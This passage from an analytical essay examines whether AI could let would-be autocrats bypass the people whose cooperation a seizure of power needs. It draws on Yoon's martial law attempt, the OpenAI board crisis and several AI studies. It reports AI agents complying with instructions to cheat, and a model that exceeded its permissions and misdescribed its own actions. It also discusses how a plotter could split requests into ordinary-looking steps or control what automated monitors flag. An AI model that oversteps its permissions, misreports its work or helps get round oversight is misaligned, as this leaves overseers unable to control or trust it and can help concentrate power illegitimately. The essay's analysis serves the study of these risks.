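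On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag the legislators out (translated in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, 2025). His defense minister had also told the counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders. The soldiers broke windows to get into the building but did not remove the legislators. Reason reports that all 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law.

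Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party, but their votes were not needed to reach a majority. They mattered more when the Assembly later tried to impeach him.

| Decision | Votes required | Opposition seats | Fewest votes needed from Yoon's party | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End martial law, December 4 | 151 | 192 | 0 | 190 |
| Impeach Yoon, December 14 | 200 | 192 | 8 | 204 |

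The first impeachment motion against Yoon failed on December 7 because most of his party's legislators boycotted the vote, according to KAAL's *South Korea's democracy held after a 6-hour power play*. A week later, at least 12 of them voted for the second motion. The party protected Yoon from removal for a week, though it had not given him the support he needed to keep martial law in force.

The first vote was unanimous, but if the police had kept out 40 more legislators, only 150 would have been inside, one short of a majority. The court attributed the Assembly's quick decision to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak 2025) also mentions the troops' lukewarm response, along with the legislators' determination.

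The soldiers' reasons for holding back are less clear. The Diplomat stresses that their orders were vague, and the colonel's stated objection was to the missing details of the mission, not to the illegality of martial law. A better-prepared plot might have given officers like him less reason to hesitate. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) adds that phones and social media make it harder for plotters to control information. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live as he climbed into the Assembly grounds.

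The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the court convicted him for using force to stop the Assembly from functioning, rather than for declaring martial law. It chose life imprisonment over death partly because the plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. The soldiers' restraint therefore does not show what they would have done if Yoon had ordered them to shoot.

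The same court sentenced the defense minister to 30 years and the national police chief to 12. It acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that the two knew of the unconstitutional aim and agreed to it. Long sentences give officers more to lose by joining an attempt that fails, so they may hesitate longer next time. But a future plotter could respond by telling subordinates less, and subordinates have less reason to refuse an order when they do not understand its purpose.

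Not all of these judgments are final. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the appeals court will rule on the insurrection charges on January 26, 2027, and that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for obstructing his arrest. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026) describes how the Presidential Security Service barricaded his residence against investigators in January 2025. His guards were thus still cooperating with him after the Assembly had impeached him.

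A concentration score calculated in November 2024 would have been mixed. It could have counted the president's emergency powers, his former schoolmates in command and his short career in the party as risks, and the opposition's majority as a safeguard. It would not have included a colonel who controlled helicopter access to the capital. The failure of this attempt is not a reason to ignore the warning signs, since GIGA still considers partisan networks in the security forces a weakness.

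### OpenAI's board and its staff

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are useful evidence of how legal control can fail when other people withhold cooperation, although they concerned control of a firm rather than a state, and nobody involved was trying to seize power by illegitimate means.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On Friday, November 17, four directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Someone counting votes under the company's documents would have correctly concluded that four people were enough to remove him. But to keep the company running afterwards, the board also needed the cooperation of OpenAI's staff and of Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers.

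Microsoft offered Altman a job and said it would hire OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, which kept only one of those four directors.

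The letter helped employees coordinate. One engineer who resigned alone would have lost a job and changed little. As signatures accumulated in public, employees could see that their colleagues were also ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Their support for Altman therefore cannot be read simply as a judgment on the board's reasons.

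The people who refused also weakened a check on the most powerful person in the company, by restoring a chief executive whom the board was responsible for supervising. A rating that counts every additional person who can refuse as a safeguard would be wrong in this case. Raters need to consider whose orders those people are likely to refuse.

Other features of the dispute do not carry over to a state. OpenAI's directors had no police, and an engineer who disobeyed them could take another well-paid job, whereas a soldier who disobeys an order may go to prison. The staff's threat took days to work, and a coup could be over by then. Systems already running in an army or a ministry would also keep running even if the engineers who built them resigned.

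### Limits of chosen cases

Four chosen cases cannot show how often concentrated power leads to a seizure. These four are well documented partly because the leaders eventually lost. Montesinos's tapes became public because one leaked and the government fell, and Korean prosecutors could question Yoon's commanders within weeks because martial law had failed. If Montesinos had kept his secrets, researchers might have taken Peru's privately owned channels for a free press. The scores described here are also reconstructions, and the important warning signs are easier to pick out when the outcome is known.

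Failed self-coups are valuable evidence because most recorded self-coups succeed. Researchers who studied only the successes would find that nearly all the leaders had emergency powers, loyal appointees and some military support, but could not tell which of these mattered. Yoon had emergency powers and loyal appointees, but his attempt failed when people further down the chain of command did less than he asked. Castillo's failure in 2022 suggests that the army's support matters, since Fujimori had made much the same announcement with that support and succeeded. But two Peruvian presidents, 30 years apart, are too few to rule out other explanations, such as Fujimori's greater popularity.

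A high success rate can also hide how often refusal works. Suppose that 100 presidents would like to stage a self-coup, and that 40 of them have the army's support. Of those 40, 35 try and 30 succeed. Of the other 60, only five try and one succeeds. That makes 31 successes in 40 attempts, or 78 percent, which is close to the rate in Zhu's data. This rate leaves out the 55 presidents who lacked the army's support and never tried, many of them because they expected officers to refuse.

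Such refusals occasionally become public. After losing Brazil's 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro met with the heads of the armed forces to discuss a draft decree that would keep him in power. The army and air force commanders later testified that they had refused to take part, and he never issued the decree. Their answers are known because prosecutors investigated the plot. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in 2025 of attempting a coup.

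## Tests of whether AI systems replace human cooperation

Control of an AI company helps someone act alone only if its systems can do work that people would otherwise have to agree to do. Suppose a president wants to strike 50,000 opposition voters off the register, which would take 100 clerks a month. If a model can do it overnight, whoever controls the model no longer needs the clerks, who could have refused. If the clerks still have to approve each name, they can still refuse, and the model's owner is only another supplier to the ministry. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought argue that AI could eventually take over such work entirely. Researchers have begun to test parts of that argument, mostly with tasks much less extreme than a seizure of power.

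### Dishonest instructions to people and to machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and AI systems respond to the same instructions to cheat. In one task, someone reports ten die rolls and earns one cent per point reported, up to 60 cents. In the other, participants earn money by sorting numbers, then declare their income and pay 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax.

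In the die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied in about 25 to 40 percent of cases across the two tasks, while the AI systems complied in about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. Both followed instructions to report honestly almost every time. The difference in cheating remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent instructions written for the other, so the way people address machines did not cause it.

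The difference matters more when a plan needs several agents. Suppose falsifying an election count takes five officials, each of whom has a 40 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is about 1 percent. If five copies of one AI system replace them and always respond alike, the chance that all five comply is 60 percent, using the compliance rate from the tax task. Identical copies also refuse together, but a plotter can then reword the request or try another model.

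The experiment may overstate how often people would refuse in a real seizure of power. Refusing cost the human agents a few cents, while an official who refuses an illegal order may lose a job or go to prison. The Korean police, for example, initially helped close off the National Assembly. But both people and machines might refuse more often if asked to hurt someone. The AI systems complied less often in the tax task than in the die-roll task, possibly because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong.

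In two earlier experiments, Köbis and colleagues studied the people giving the orders. Participants either reported the die rolls themselves or instructed a simple computer program in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
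| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they did not have to describe the cheating explicitly. A minister might likewise find it easier to tell an AI system to "prevent disruption at parliament" than to order the arrest of legislators. A vague order can fail with human subordinates, as when a colonel in Seoul delayed helicopters because their mission was unclear.

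### Who can add or remove the safeguards

Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting the rolls is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting them. They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or at the end of the user's message.

GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. In the die-roll task, the three newer models usually kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. That combination was also the most effective in the tax task, where most other warnings at the end of the message also worked.

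The strongest safeguard therefore had to name the specific offense, and someone had to attach it to each request. A parliament could require its election office's software to include a ban on deleting eligible voters. But a plotter who controls the software can remove the ban, so it protects better against a dishonest clerk than against the head of the office or of the AI company.

A system prompt can also make a model promote authoritarian attitudes. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them promote such attitudes more. The models gave far fewer authoritarian answers in realistic tasks than on psychological questionnaires, so a questionnaire score is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a government ministry.

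### Requests for help in gaining power

The four models in the cheating experiments are several generations old. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 more recent models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, with requests for help in shifting power. In some requests the user gains power at nobody's expense, in others someone else loses power but the user gains none, and in "power grabs" the user takes power from someone else. A fourth group shifts no power but might still prompt a refusal, such as a request for dark fiction.

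| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Shift no power, but touch on a sensitive subject | 20.3% |

The models refused 13.8 percent of requests for help with power grabs when the target was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. Martorell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing substantial that advanced the user's goal, so the models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

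Models refused power grabs more often than the first two rates combined would predict (17.6 percent), which suggests that they respond to something specific about taking power. But models that refused more power grabs also tended to refuse more of the other requests, including those that shifted no power. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to recognize an abuse of power.

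The models' average refusal rates across the three kinds of power-shifting request ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 percent. A plotter who could choose among models would look for one that rarely refuses, so the average across models overstates the protection that refusals offer.

Plots may also involve AI systems passing instructions to one another. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. More frequent refusal would make a fully automated chain of command less reliable, but Martorell and colleagues point out that it also gives AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

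None of these requests was for help with a coup, and none mentioned illegal methods. Each model received each request only once, so the results do not measure what a persistent user could obtain. The models also answered without the step-by-step reasoning that many can use. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning lowered the refusal rate on average. Models might refuse an explicit request for help arresting judges far more often, but a careful plotter would divide the work into steps that look as ordinary as the requests in this test.

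### How much laboratory work still needs staff

AI companies use AI more intensively than most ministries do, so their records are an early indication of how far it can replace skilled staff. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude does none of the measured work without human involvement.

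Anthropic produced the 26 percent figure itself and notes in its post that its own models made the ratings. The ratings were based on Slack messages and other internal records, so the result may depend on what employees happened to write down. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in one survey as negative, and recommended a larger sample.

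Even an accurate figure would not mean that Anthropic could do without 26 percent of its researchers. A supervisor can still stop a task or report it. But if each researcher supervises more work, fewer people need to know about a secret project. If building a hidden loyalty into a model once took eight engineers, and each can now supervise four times as much work, two would be enough, even with people still supervising all of it.

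Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, Fortune (2026) reports, and the company's engineers deliver about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review has become the bottleneck. A plotter inside the company would still have to get past a reviewer or persuade one to ignore what they saw. That protection would weaken if reviewers approved code without reading it carefully, or if the company had AI do the review too.

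AI already does much of the monitoring of other AI systems. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. Mint reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes roughly 50 of the most serious cases to people. A few people who controlled what the monitors flag could hide a project from nearly everyone else, even if automated monitoring is a sensible way to handle so much activity.

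METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. It found that researchers mainly use the models as assistants, not as replacements.

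ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR about early signs that this could change soon. METR worked independently, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimates properly.

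For now, the head of an AI laboratory depends on skilled staff to build the next model. That dependence gave OpenAI's employees their bargaining power in 2023. But running a finished model takes far less cooperation than building a new one, and a short seizure of power might need only the finished model.

### Systems that go beyond their orders

An AI system that never refuses can still be unreliable. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first and did not always describe its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

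A plotter would have good reason to avoid such a system. An agent told to search officials' messages could expose the plot by secretly sending some of them to an outside service. If it then reports that it stayed within its instructions, the plotter will not know about the leak.

But this kind of disobedience is a poor safeguard for everyone else. An agent that exceeds its instructions may not protect the law, and its mistakes could make an attempted seizure more dangerous. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem. A model that reliably stays within its instructions is safer for honest users, but it is also more useful to a plotter unless it refuses illegal instructions.

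Training a model to finish difficult tasks can also make it harder to keep the model within limits. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up before completing a task, and that OpenAI found it hard to combine this persistence with respect for limits. Some obstacles in an office are deliberate checks, such as a required signature. If the signature were missing, an official might stop and ask questions, while an agent trained to work around obstacles might look for another way to complete the order.

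### Replacing soldiers

All of these tests involve office work such as filling in reports, giving advice and writing code. They are relevant to whether AI could replace the clerks, analysts and programmers a seizure of power might need, but whether a model will falsify a tax declaration does not indicate whether a machine could hold a building or would fire on a crowd. Armed force also requires equipment that works under attack, and crews to fuel and repair it.

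The case that AI will replace soldiers so far rests mostly on what future systems might do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes it very hard for a president to get their active help. Robots that followed the president's orders would remove this obstacle, and Davidson thinks programming them to do so might currently be legal.

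Davidson suggests that controlling 10 percent of the robots could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A common proposal is to make military AI stand aside when officials disagree about who is in charge, but if Davidson is right, that could help whoever controls the few machines that still act. To assess the danger, an analyst would need to know how many weapons can operate without a crew, who can change their instructions, and how the weapons respond to conflicting orders.

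### Winning or doing without public consent

A new ruler also needs most of the public to accept, or at least not resist, the seizure. AI could help with propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down.

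These operations targeted people in other countries, so the results apply only indirectly to a government addressing its own citizens. They show that AI can do some of the work of propagandists who might otherwise refuse, but not that anyone believed the propaganda or that believing it would keep people from protesting. Hungary's voters removed Orbán despite his large advantage in friendly media.

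A ruler may also try to govern without the public's consent. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that had to return power to civilians because dissatisfaction was so widespread and the country could not function without the rest of society's cooperation. He thinks AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate in this way. Anthropic's figures are weak support for that view, because they cover research at a single AI company and not the ports, hospitals and power stations that a military government would also have to keep running.
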